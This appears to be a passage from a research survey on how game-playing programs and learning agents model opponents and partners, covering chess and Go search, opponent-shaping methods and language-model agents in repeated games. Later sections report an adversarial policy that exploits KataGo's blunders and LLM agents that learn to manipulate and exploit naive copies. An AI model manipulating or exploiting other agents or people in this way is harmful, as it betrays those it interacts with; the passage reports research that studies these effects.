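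Overestimating the opponent can also make a bad position worse. *Using Knowledge about the Opponent in Game-Tree Search* (Jansen, 1992) mentions several cases in which a chess program gave up material for no apparent reason. The program was avoiding a checkmate that its opponent could not have found.

AlphaGo, DeepMind's first champion Go program, won four of its five games against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in history, in 2016, but played badly after losing its lead in the fourth game. Lee's move 78 surprised the commentators, and AlphaGo replied with a mistake. Demis Hassabis, who led the team, wrote that the value network estimated AlphaGo's chance of winning at about 70 per cent at move 79 and that the estimate "dived" at move 87 (WGBH, *After Three Losses, Master Go Player Scores a Win Against Computer*, 2016). AlphaGo then made a series of very poor moves and resigned after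 move 180 (Google, *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*, 2016).

Even after AlphaGo's estimated chance of winning dropped, it was probably still too high for every move to look equally lost, so indifference is an unlikely explanation for the poor moves. DeepMind had set AlphaGo to resign when the estimate fell below 20 per cent, and the program played on for more than 90 moves after the drop.

Mile Gu of Nanyang Technological University, quoted by 9to5Google, offered a different explanation. In Gu's account, when all reasonable moves have a low chance of winning, AlphaGo favours those that reverse the game unless the opponent replies at exactly the right point. This would mean AlphaGo was underestimating its opponent, as an averaging search does when it has spent too few visits on the refutation. The game record can't settle which explanation is right. Neither explains the mistake at move 79, which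 AlphaGo made while its estimate still had it winning.

### Queen against rook

Jansen tested the value of resisting in the endgame of king and queen against king and rook. The queen's side can usually force a win, but people find it difficult, and the game is drawn if 50 moves pass without a capture. Jansen's program always defended with the rook, using a database of how many moves the win would take from any position. Its opponents were the chess computer ChipTest and human players ranging from club players to an International Master. The humans won only two of their 36 games listed in Jansen's thesis, although many sessions stopped early.

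A perfect defender chooses the move that holds out longest against perfect play. When several moves tied, as they often do, one of Jansen's defenders chose among them at random, while another chose the move after which the smallest share of the attacker's possible replies were best. Like the tie-breaking rule in bao, the second method does no worse against a perfect attacker.

The harder choices showed no visible gain over random tie-breaking. A National Master, the International Master and ChipTest each attacked against both defenders, and Jansen recorded how many moves each mistake added to the win. Over about 310 turns, his figures give an average loss of 0.88 moves a turn against random tie-breaking and 0.89 against the harder choices. Counting best replies is a crude measure of difficulty, because a person may find the only good move at once if it is a check.

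Jansen therefore wrote other defending programs that predicted human replies from simple habits, such as a liking for checks. They could also choose a move that shortened the attacker's win, up to a fixed limit. In one game, the defender's king could go to g6, where the win would take 19 moves, or to f6, where it would take 18. The attacker had five best replies to g6, each making an obvious threat, but only one to f6, a quiet king move. The program gave up one move by choosing f6, and the International Master replied with a natural queen move that lengthened the win by four moves.

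Over whole games, such exchanges roughly cancelled. The table gives the moves lost per turn, averaged over the attackers in each series.

| Most the defender could concede on a move | Attackers' loss against perfect defence | Attackers' loss against the tricky defender | The same, minus the defender's concessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 moves | 0.99 | 1.36 | 0.94 |
| 3 moves | 0.95 | 1.28 | 0.99 |

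An attacker who loses less than one move a turn makes progress, because each turn also brings the win one move closer. The tricky defenders provoked clearly more errors, but made concessions of their own to do so. Their advantage over perfect defence, mentioned earlier, was therefore in provoking mistakes, and was not shown to improve results. In an article based on the thesis, Jansen (1993) says only that such play "may lead to a better overall performance".

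His mathematical model suggests that the limits were too generous. Suppose the attacker errs half the time and the program wrongly predicts whether a given position will produce an error with probability e. A concession then pays only if the attacker's typical mistake is more than

1 / (1 − 2e)

times as large as the concession. If e is 0.25, the factor is 2. Mistakes in 24 master games averaged 2.24 moves, so conceding one move would pay but conceding three or four would not. A defender limited to one-move concessions did better than random perfect defence against two of the weaker attackers and slightly worse against the International Master, in very few games. When the concession is zero, as in a tie, any prediction better than chance helps.

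A later mathematical study, *Reference Fallible Endgame Play*, reaches a compatible result. Once a winning attacker is competent enough, the defender should never play a worse move to set a trap. Choosing between equally good moves remains useful as long as the attacker is fallible.

### Playing for points

The same indifference affects Go programs that estimate only their chance of winning. When the chance is close to 0 or 1, good and bad moves have almost the same value. Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2019), in *SAI*, addressed this on a 9-by-9 board with a network that predicts two numbers for each position. One is α, the player's expected lead in points, and the other is β, which shows how certain that lead is. With x bonus points, the player's chance of winning would be

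1 / (1 + exp(−β(α + x)))

In an invented example, β is 1 and the program must choose between falling 8 points behind and falling 12 behind. Its chances of winning are 0.03 and 0.0006 per cent, a difference that a small error in the network could hide. If the program adds 10 imaginary points to its score, the chances become 88 and 12 per cent, and it clearly favours the smaller deficit. This is the better choice because a weak opponent may still give away 8 points.

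SAI averages the chance of winning over a range of hypothetical point bonuses. A setting λ controls how far the range extends. At 0 there is no bonus, and at 1 the range can reach the bonus that would make the position even. When the program is ahead, the bonus counts against it, so it favours moves that increase its lead. SAI can therefore take the size of a lead or deficit into account without predicting the opponent's mistakes.

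Morandin and colleagues tested three strong networks against a much weaker one that began with two extra stones, while the strong side received 6.5 points of komi. Two of the three won less than 5 per cent of games with λ at 0, but 12.0 and 22.5 per cent with λ at 0.5. The third network did not improve, and none of the three gained further when λ was raised to 1. Each setting had 400 games, so the two improvements are unlikely to be due to chance. The effect was inconsistent at smaller handicaps.

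The benefit was clearer in won positions. As White against the same weak network, Leela Zero, which maximizes only its chance of winning, won all 200 games, while SAI with λ at 1 won 194. Two strong amateurs then scored 20 games from each set without knowing which program had played. Leela Zero won by an average of 6.3 points and SAI by 16.0. The amateurs found no inferior moves by the winner in 11 of Leela Zero's games and 18 of SAI's.

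This way of playing wins fewer games against equal opponents. When the strong networks played copies of themselves as Black, raising λ from 0 to 1 cut their win rate from 30.0 to 11.5 per cent. When the program used the higher setting only if it estimated that it was ahead, Black won 29.3 per cent of games. Most of the drop therefore came from playing for points while behind. A player trailing an equal opponent may need a risky move that could win the game rather than a safe one that reduces the margin of defeat.

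### Imagined coalitions

In games with three or more players, a program can also overestimate the opposition by assuming that the other players cooperate against it. Paranoid search does this by treating all opponents as one player whose only aim is to lower the program's score. The alternative, max^n, assumes that each player maximises their own score.

The table adds an invented move, d, to an example from Sturtevant and Bowling. Player 1 moves first, and player 2's reply decides the outcome. The numbers in brackets are the scores of players 1, 2 and 3.

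| Player 1's move | Outcomes player 2 can choose | Value in paranoid search | Value in max^n | Value in soft-max^n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (1, 3, 5) or (6, 1, 3) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| b | (6, 4, 0) or (3, 5, 2) | **3** | 3 | 3 |
| c | (6, 4, 0) or (1, 4, 5) | 1 | **6** | 6 or 1, average 3.5 |
| d | (5, 4, 1) or (2, 1, 7) | 2 | 5 | **5** |

Paranoid search chooses b, which guarantees 3 points. It rejects d because player 2 could hold player 1 to 2 points, although player 2 would give up 3 points by doing so. Max^n chooses c, which could give player 1 a score of 6. But player 2 scores 4 either way after c, and max^n breaks the tie by assuming the first outcome listed.

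In a two-player zero-sum game, the paranoid assumption is ordinary minimax, because hurting the opponent is the same as helping oneself. With more players, hurting an opponent doesn't always help oneself. Sturtevant and Bowling call the paranoid method's guarantee overly pessimistic, since opponents would have to sacrifice their own scores and coordinate perfectly to hold a player to it. If all three players in a game searched this way, each would presumably give up points to guard against an alliance that didn't exist.

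Max^n has the opposite weakness. Sturtevant and Bowling cite work on four-player chess in which it did poorly because it ignored small collaborations that could quickly eliminate a player.

Their remedy, soft-max^n, drops an outcome only if the opponent would certainly prefer another. In the example it keeps both outcomes of c, averages them to 3.5 and chooses d. The program can also use a different rule at the root, such as comparing worst cases.

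In the Spades experiments, the general assumption was only that opponents would rather make their bids than miss them, whether or not they wanted extra tricks. Cautious programs using soft-max^n with this assumption won 68.5 per cent against trick-takers that modelled them correctly and 53.5 per cent against trick-takers that did not, about 15 and 10 percentage points more than with the wrong model. Against other cautious programs that modelled them correctly, they won 46.0 per cent, compared with 37.2 per cent for programs that wrongly expected trick-takers. A correct model did better than the general assumption in each case.

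A program can move towards a correct model of its opponent during play by ruling out aims that don't fit the opponent's choices. Over 900 hands, it could do this about once every six hands, and a game lasted about 15 hands. But every opponent was one of three known types, and a person might fit none of them.

These experiments tested wrong assumptions about opponents' goals rather than their strength, and none of the programs used paranoid search. They show that a wrong model can hurt a player's results badly in a three-player game, but they don't measure how much a player loses by wrongly assuming that the opponents are allied.

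### When both players overestimate each other

In the trap calculation, players who overestimated each other both played safe. KataGo's conservative setting similarly favours simple positions. Two chess engines that both used negative contempt would probably exchange pieces early and accept repetitions, so their games would be shorter and more often drawn. This prediction follows from how the settings work, but nobody appears to have tested it.

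Draw counts between strong engines would barely reveal the effect. Joshi's engine already drew about 95 games in 100 in ordinary self-play, so the count could rise by only about five. An experimenter would need weaker engines or openings that favour one side, and could then count how often the favoured side let a winning advantage go. A stronger engine could also measure how many points each side gave up to keep the position simple.

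Mutual overestimation should also be harder for the players to discover than mutual underestimation. A player who sets a bad trap sees the opponent refute it, but a player who declines to set a good one never learns that the opponent would have fallen for it. If both sides of a self-play program decline, the difficult position doesn't reach the board and the network gets no result to learn from. Because its evaluations of such positions are poor, it may then continue to overestimate their risk. The random moves in AlphaZero-style training would bring some of these positions onto the board anyway. No published experiment seems to have trained a network on games between players that overestimate each other, so how much it would still fail to learn is unknown.

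## Learning agents that model one another

The programs discussed so far make assumptions about an opponent's next moves. When two agents learn by playing each other, the opponent's strategy also changes between games. An agent can treat that strategy as fixed, or it can predict how the opponent will learn, which requires another assumption about what the opponent can do.

Many games used to study such agents are not zero-sum, so two wrong assumptions can leave both agents worse off, or both better off.

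### Anticipating the opponent's next learning step

A naive learner treats its opponent as a fixed part of the environment. Its behaviour depends on a list of numbers called parameters, written θ₁ for agent 1 and θ₂ for agent 2. If V₁ is the total reward agent 1 can expect, a naive agent 1 repeatedly makes the change

θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ ∇₁V₁

Here ∇₁V₁ is the gradient, the direction in which a small change in agent 1's parameters raises its reward fastest, and δ is the step size.

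Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, proposed a method called LOLA. A LOLA agent assumes that its opponent is a naive learner about to take a step of η∇₂V₂, and it tries to maximise its own reward after that step. This adds a term to the update:

θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ ∇₁V₁ + δη (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂

The new term combines two effects: how changing the opponent's parameters would affect agent 1's reward, and how changing agent 1's parameters would alter the opponent's next learning step. A LOLA agent therefore adjusts its play partly to influence what the opponent learns, which researchers call opponent shaping.

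When two LOLA agents play each other, each assumes the other is a naive learner, although the other is also trying to shape how its opponent learns. Each therefore underestimates the other's learning rather than its skill at choosing moves.

### Cooperation from a shared mistake

Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA in the iterated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, each player chooses to cooperate or defect. Each gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the cooperator −3. Defecting gives a player a higher score in any single round, but a player in a repeated game can reward cooperation and punish defection. Tit-for-tat does this by cooperating first and then copying the opponent's last choice.

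An agent's policy in this experiment consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Foerster and colleagues used exact gradients to train 50 pairs of each kind.

| Pair | Play consistent with tit-for-tat | Average reward per round |
|---|---|---|
| Two naive learners | 20.8% | −1.98 |
| Two LOLA agents | 81.0% | −1.06 |

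Naive learners almost always ended up defecting. A LOLA agent calculates that if it answers cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection, a naive opponent will learn to cooperate. When both agents use LOLA, each wrongly assumes the other is naive, but the mistake does no harm because both move towards tit-for-tat.

A second-order LOLA agent assumes that its opponent is an ordinary LOLA agent. By the logic of M*, a player should reason exactly one level deeper than its opponent, so the second-order agent should do best against a LOLA agent, where its assumption is correct. The table gives each learner's average reward per round against the same LOLA opponent.

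| Learner | Its assumption about the LOLA opponent | Its reward | The opponent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Does not learn | −1.54 | −1.28 |
| LOLA | Is a naive learner | −1.04 | −1.04 |
| Second-order LOLA | Is a LOLA agent | −1.17 | −1.14 |

The correct assumption made both sides slightly worse off. Foerster and colleagues take this as a sign that agents have no reason to keep adding higher orders. The comparison covers one game and one step size, so it is weak evidence for a general rule.

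LOLA also helped in the ordinary version of matching pennies, a zero-sum game whose only equilibrium is for both players to choose heads or tails at random with equal probability. LOLA agents reached this equilibrium in 98.8 per cent of cases, while naive learners never did. In a tournament against older learning methods, LOLA had the highest average reward in the prisoner's dilemma but finished near the middle in matching pennies.

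These agents knew their opponent's parameters exactly. Foerster and colleagues also tried a game in which a red and a blue agent collect coins, and an agent loses two points when the other takes a coin of its colour. Naive learners took coins regardless of colour. About 80 per cent of the coins LOLA agents picked up were their own colour, but this fell to about 60 per cent when they had to infer the opponent's parameters from its moves.

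### Arrogance on a tandem

Letcher, Foerster and colleagues (2018), in *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games*, constructed a game in which the shared mistake hurts both agents. Two riders sit on a tandem facing opposite ways and pedal with forces x and y. Each wants to minimise its own loss:

L₁ = (x + y)² − 2x and L₂ = (x + y)² − 2y

The squared term punishes the riders for working against each other, and the other term rewards each for pedalling forwards.

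With a learning rate of 0.1, a naive rider changes its force by −0.2 × (x + y − 1) at every step. Two naive riders therefore stop changing when x + y reaches 1, where their losses add up to 0. If two LOLA riders are at this point, each calculates that if it pushes one unit harder, the other will ease off by 0.2. Both push harder, and they settle at x + y = 4/3, where their average loss is 4/9. Letcher and colleagues call this behaviour "arrogant".

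If the assumption is true and the other rider is naive, the same equations show that x + y settles at 1.125. The LOLA rider then increases its force by 0.025 at every step while the naive rider reduces its force by the same amount, so the LOLA rider's loss keeps falling. As with the trap move, a strategy that exploits a weaker opponent hurts both players when each uses it against an equal.

Letcher and colleagues' remedy, stable opponent shaping, limits how far an agent acts on its assumption about the opponent. It starts from an older method, LookAhead, in which an agent predicts the opponent's next step but doesn't try to influence it. Stable opponent shaping adds LOLA's shaping term with a weight p between 0 and 1. The agent reduces p if the shaping term would reverse the direction of the LookAhead update, and also as the gradients approach zero.

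Losses on the tandem game averaged 0 over 300 training runs. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents learned tit-for-tat about as often as LOLA agents did, whereas LookAhead agents mostly defected. Cooperation therefore required influencing the opponent, but only up to a point. Each agent still wrongly assumes that the other is naive, so the method works like the safeguards in opponent-model search that limit how much a player risks on its model.

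### Making the assumption correct

The obvious explanation for the arrogance is that the agents misjudge each other. Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022), in *COLA*, tested this by removing the error. Let f₁ and f₂ be the steps that the two agents take. The steps are consistent if each is the best small change given the other:

f₁ = −α∇₁L₁(θ₁, θ₂ + f₂) and f₂ = −α∇₂L₂(θ₁ + f₁, θ₂)

where α is both the learning rate and the rate each agent expects of the other. One way to solve these equations is to go from second-order LOLA to third-order and so on, but the chain may not settle. On the tandem with α = 1, the predicted steps roughly double with each level. COLA instead trains two neural networks to produce steps that satisfy both equations as closely as possible.

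Willi and colleagues proved that consistent agents can still overshoot on the tandem. At a learning rate of 0.1, the chain of higher orders converges, and in the limit the riders come to rest at x + y = 1.17, with an average loss of 0.20 each. A correct assumption more than halves the loss from LOLA's 0.44 but does not eliminate it. Each rider predicts the other's response correctly but still tries to make the other give way.

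Consistency had clearer benefits when agents expected each other to learn in large steps. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. Agents using stable opponent shaping or the usual approximate form of LOLA crashed, while COLA agents swerved. In a bargaining game, one player proposes how to split 10 dollars and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. Only COLA agents consistently reached an even split. When agents expected small learning steps, however, those trained with every method proposed the unfair split, and all of them defected in the prisoner's dilemma.

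*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) drops assumptions about how the opponent learns. Its agents play 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma and can use the full history so far to choose each action. In training, half of an agent's games are against another learning agent and half are against a fixed strategy drawn at random, and the agent is not told which it is facing.

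Weis and colleagues tried two training methods, and the agents learned to cooperate under both. However, the agents ended up defecting if they trained only with other learners or if they received a description of each opponent at the start. Correct information about the opponent made the outcome worse for both players.

Weis and colleagues explain this with a series of experiments. Agents trained against varied strategies learn to work out which one they face and adapt to it during the game. That makes them open to extortion, in which an opponent makes cooperation their best reply but keeps the larger share of the reward. A new agent trained against a frozen copy of such an agent learned to extort it. Two extortioners trained against each other then pushed each other towards cooperation. An agent that already knows its opponent has no need to adapt during the game, so this process never starts.

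This resembles what happens between two LOLA agents, except that here each agent infers its opponent's behaviour from the game. The evidence comes from small networks playing a single game, with ten training runs per condition.

### Estimating precision during play

An agent can also estimate how strong its opponent is. *Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games* (Mahlau, Schubert and Rosenhahn, 2024) introduces Albatross, a program for games in which everyone moves at the same time. A player in these games must choose a move before seeing the opponent's, so it depends more on its prediction.

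Albatross measures a player's strength by precision, the λ of the logit rule, which ranges from 0 for random play to 10 for nearly perfect play. Mahlau and colleagues call λ the temperature, although a higher value means less randomness.

In the first of two training stages, a network called the proxy learns how players of any given precision behave. At the start of each training game, the program draws a precision at random and gives it to all the players. It then searches a few moves ahead and solves for the quantal response equilibrium at each position. In the second stage, another network receives the other players' precisions as inputs, uses the proxy to predict their moves, and learns a nearly optimal response.

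During a real game, Albatross must estimate the precision from the moves it sees. It chooses the λ that makes those moves most likely, which is the one with the highest value of

Σ [λu(a) − ln Σ exp(λu(b))]

The outer sum runs over the observed moves. For each observed move a, u(a) is its value to the opponent, and the inner sum runs over all the moves b the opponent could have chosen. Mahlau and colleagues proved that the formula has no local maximum lower than its global maximum, so a simple search finds the best λ.

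An opponent's precision can be estimated from its choices in the earlier trap, where it has one refutation and two mistakes that each lose 6 points. If it faces ten such choices and finds the refutation nine times, its most likely precision is 0.48. If it finds the refutation only four times, the estimate is 0.05. The two players who underestimated each other had a true precision of 0.48 and an assumed precision of 0.05, so ten observations could have corrected their mistake. But the estimate is rough after so few moves, and finding the refutation eight times instead of nine would lower it from 0.48 to 0.35.

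Albatross models a weak player as believing that everyone else is equally weak. Mahlau and colleagues argue that a weak player meeting a strong one for the first time cannot know the strong player's strategy. The modelled opponent therefore underestimates Albatross, while Albatross is designed to estimate its opponent's strength correctly. The reported tournament included only one copy of Albatross, so it does not show what happens when two copies model each other this way.

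Mahlau and colleagues tested competitive play in Battlesnake, a game in which snakes on a grid try to outlive one another. They compared Albatross with a version of AlphaZero adapted to simultaneous moves, giving both the same training time. Albatross did consistently better against tree-search opponents, usually by the widest margin when the opponents searched least. The two programs did about equally well against strong opponents.

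In one variant, the gap was largest against opponents of medium strength, which used about 1,000 search steps a move. AlphaZero assumed perfect play, so its search did not account for inferior moves that were still good enough to win these opponents some games. Adapting to the opponent also helped Albatross finish first in a four-player tournament. AlphaZero scored 9.99 out of 10 on the same measure of precision, so its problem came from its assumption about the other players rather than from its own errors.

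The method has to observe a player for some time before its estimates are reliable. This took 20 to 30 moves in the cooperative game Overcooked, while games in one Battlesnake variant last at most 24 moves. A single number also cannot represent a player who plays well in one kind of position and badly in another.

### Partners who are expected to be perfect

When players share a goal, overestimating the other becomes the more dangerous mistake. Suppose we replace the trap with a joint plan that gains 4 points if the partner does its part and loses 2 if it does not. An agent that expects the partner to succeed 90% of the time values the plan at +3.4. If the partner succeeds only 20% of the time, the plan averages −0.8, and the agent should have chosen the safe move worth 0. The minimax guarantee does not protect the agent here, because a partner's errors hurt both players.

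Self-play encourages this overestimation, since an agent that has only played with copies of itself expects a partner who knows its habits. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) tested the consequences in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks share a kitchen, put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup and deliver it. Both get 20 points for each soup, and a game lasts 400 steps.

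Carroll and colleagues recorded people playing together in five kitchens, with about 16 usable games for each. They trained two imitations of human play on separate halves of the recordings, one to be a training partner for a new agent and the other to simulate a human in the tests. Agents trained by self-play scored very well with themselves and far worse with the simulated human. The agent trained with the first imitation did much better with the simulated human, which it had not encountered in training.

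In one kitchen, the self-play agents used only the top pot, so when a human filled the bottom one, the agent waited for soup and never got any. In another kitchen, where the cooks walk around a ring, the agents expected everyone to go in the same direction and kept colliding with their partners until the partners gave way.

In an experiment with planning programs, scores depended heavily on the accuracy of the partner model. One program computed the best joint plan on the assumption that its partner would move efficiently, and its score fell sharply when the simulated human was slower. Giving it an exact model of the simulated human recovered much of the loss. When it was given the other, slightly different imitation instead, the program got stuck in loops and could do much worse.

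Carroll and colleagues then paired the trained agents with 60 people recruited online. The agent trained with an imitation of a human player scored significantly higher overall than the self-play agents. It scored higher in three kitchens and about the same as the best self-play agent in the other two. The advantage was smaller than in the simulations, probably because real people learned the self-play agents' habits and worked around them.

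The agent may have benefited from training with a less predictable partner rather than from learning about humans in particular. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely, because agents trained with a population of other agents did no better than those trained by self-play. Later work suggests that varied partners help more than that result implied. One method, Fictitious Co-Play, trains an agent with copies of several self-play agents saved at different stages of their training, so that it meets weak partners as well as strong ones.

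Variety in strength may not be enough. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a person who dislikes onions and wants to make tomato soup. An agent trained by Fictitious Co-Play added onions anyway, which made the soup worthless. The remedy is to train with partners that have their own preferences, even when those preferences lower the score. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), 25 people played with four agents in the ring-shaped kitchen. Only the agent trained with partners who followed deliberately different conventions scored higher on average than an expert human partner.

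Albatross reached similar results by estimating its partner's precision. When the partner is closer to the counter, Albatross leaves the finished soup to them and starts on the next one if it estimates that they are competent, but delivers the soup itself if it estimates that they play close to randomly. Paired with an imitation of human players, it scored 37.6 per cent more on average than PECAN, the previous best method, which sorts partners into three levels of skill. It scored higher than PECAN in every kitchen except one in which neither cook can finish a soup alone.

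Mahlau and colleagues also fixed the precision that Albatross assumed its partner had. Small errors in this estimate made little difference, but a large overestimate lowered the score significantly. A deliberately low estimate is safer with a partner than with an opponent, because it mainly leads the agent to do more of the work itself.

### Strong engines with weak teammates

Chess engines have the same difficulty with partners. *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024) pairs a strong senior engine with a weak junior, a version of Maia that imitates players rated 1100. In the tag-team game, a coin toss before each move decides which teammate chooses it, and the two cannot consult. In hand and brain, the other game, the senior names a type of piece and the junior chooses a move for a piece of that type.

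The opposing team always paired Leela as the senior with the same kind of junior. Hamade and colleagues built three alternatives to Leela. The first adds tree search to Maia, so its search models every player as a junior. The second searches two plies ahead and averages over who might move, using models of all the players. The third is a version of Leela trained further on team games.

All three alternatives beat Leela's team in both games. The look-ahead engine did best at tag team, with 66 per cent of the points, and the Maia search did best at hand and brain, with 60 per cent. But in ordinary chess against Leela, the look-ahead engine scored 14 per cent and the Maia search 0.5 per cent. Plain Maia did not produce the same gains as a senior, so weakness alone was not an advantage.

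Leela plays moves that are good only if someone as strong as Leela follows them up. A weaker senior that allows for its partner avoids such moves. Part of the tag-team result also came from traps for the opposing team's weak junior. Hamade and colleagues measured a move's error as the winning chances it gives away. The look-ahead engine's play added about 1.4 percentage points to the opposing junior's average error, while Leela's play had no such effect. The same correct model of a weak player therefore helped the engine spare its partner difficult decisions and give them to the opponent.

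### An exact model of a strong opponent

An accurate model can also help against an opponent that is otherwise stronger. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs solely to beat KataGo. When the attacker searches, it uses its own network for its own moves and KataGo's network for KataGo's moves. It won more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo at settings that make KataGo stronger than any human.

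The attacker wins by leading KataGo into positions where KataGo makes serious blunders, not by playing Go well. It has learned which mistakes this particular opponent makes, rather than underestimating or overestimating KataGo in general. Opponent-model search was intended to use much the same kind of knowledge.

Programs using opponent-model search often treated their own errors as the opponent's. Wang and colleagues' attacker trains on the results of games against KataGo, a safeguard those programs lacked. If it wrongly evaluates a position as a trap for KataGo, it loses from that position and learns to avoid it.

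KataGo has no comparable information about the attacker. Self-play trained it for opponents that play as it does, not for one that is poor at Go but skilled at provoking one kind of blunder. A measure of general strength would not help either, because it would rate the attacker as weak without revealing the danger.

The attack also worked against superhuman Go programs other than KataGo without further training, and human experts learned to carry it out unaided. Wang and colleagues then attacked versions of KataGo that had trained against such adversaries and found that the underlying vulnerability remained. Training on known attacks had taught the program about particular losses without giving it a correct general understanding of the positions. Such attacks are therefore a demanding test of Joshi's hope that search-contempt would protect a network against adversaries.

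### Language models as opponents

Language models now also learn by playing against each other. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained pairs of copies of Gemma 2, a small model with 2 billion parameters, on repeated games. One copy, the naive learner, treated its opponent as fixed and updated after every 20-round episode. The other, the shaper, updated only after five episodes and saw a running count of earlier outcomes, so it could learn how its play affected the opponent's later behaviour.

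The table gives the average reward per round after training.

| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Its naive opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | about 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper first defected more often, then cooperated just enough to keep the naive copy cooperating, and finally exploited it almost completely. The naive copy would have earned ten times as much from mutual defection. It lost because it did not allow for an opponent that could influence its learning.

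In the stag hunt, both players do best if they hunt a stag together, but each can safely catch a hare alone. Pairs of naive learners usually ended up hunting hares, while the shaper got its partner to hunt the stag. Underestimating a partner's ability to shape one's learning is therefore harmless when the two players' interests agree. The main experiments always paired a shaper with a naive learner, so they don't show how two language-model shapers would affect each other.

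Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained several larger models on the prisoner's dilemma and two games about dividing items. They disguised the dilemma by calling its options A and B, because the models had probably read about it. The models tended to cooperate at first, but ordinary reinforcement learning made them greedy in every game. The greedy agents could also exploit GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, which cooperated too readily when set to do little reasoning.

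LOLA is impractical for such large networks because its cost grows with the square of the number of parameters. Piche and colleagues used a cheaper method, Advantage Alignment, which assumes that the opponent chooses actions by the logit rule. An action's advantage is how much better it turns out for an agent than that agent's average. When agent 1 learns from an action at time t, the method weights it by

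A₁(t) + βγA₂(t) Σ γ^(t−k) A₁(k)

The sum runs over earlier times k and measures how well agent 1 has been doing. A₂(t) is the action's advantage for agent 2, β is the precision in the logit rule, and γ makes older events count less.

In an invented example, an action has an advantage of 0.2 for agent 1 and 1 for agent 2, and βγ is 0.5. If agent 1's earlier advantages add up to +2, the weight is 0.2 + 0.5 × 1 × 2 = 1.2, and training strongly encourages the action. If those advantages add up to −2, the weight is −0.8, and training discourages the action. Agents therefore learn to help those who have treated them well and withhold help from those who have not.

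Models trained this way cooperated with each other in all three games and punished greedy players. When Piche and colleagues froze one of them and trained a naive learner against it, the learner came to cooperate because this earned more reward than exploiting the frozen model. The assumption that the opponent follows the logit rule did not have to be exactly right for this to work. Training requires access to both agents' rewards, which companies with competing agents would be unlikely to share, but the trained model can run without them.

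These experiments record what language models choose and earn, but not how rational the models expect people or each other to be. They therefore cannot establish whether the models generally overestimate or underestimate their opponents. Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker's experiment with people showed that choices alone can be misleading about this.

Rewarding a model only for winning may also be a poor way to teach it about its opponents. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) reports experiments with games in which players hide their roles, try to identify one another and vote. Models trained only on the final result did not reliably improve at this, because it is hard to tell from one result which of many judgements was wrong. They improved when training also rewarded them for reading other players correctly and for influencing them, and human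 judges then rated their play as more competent and persuasive.
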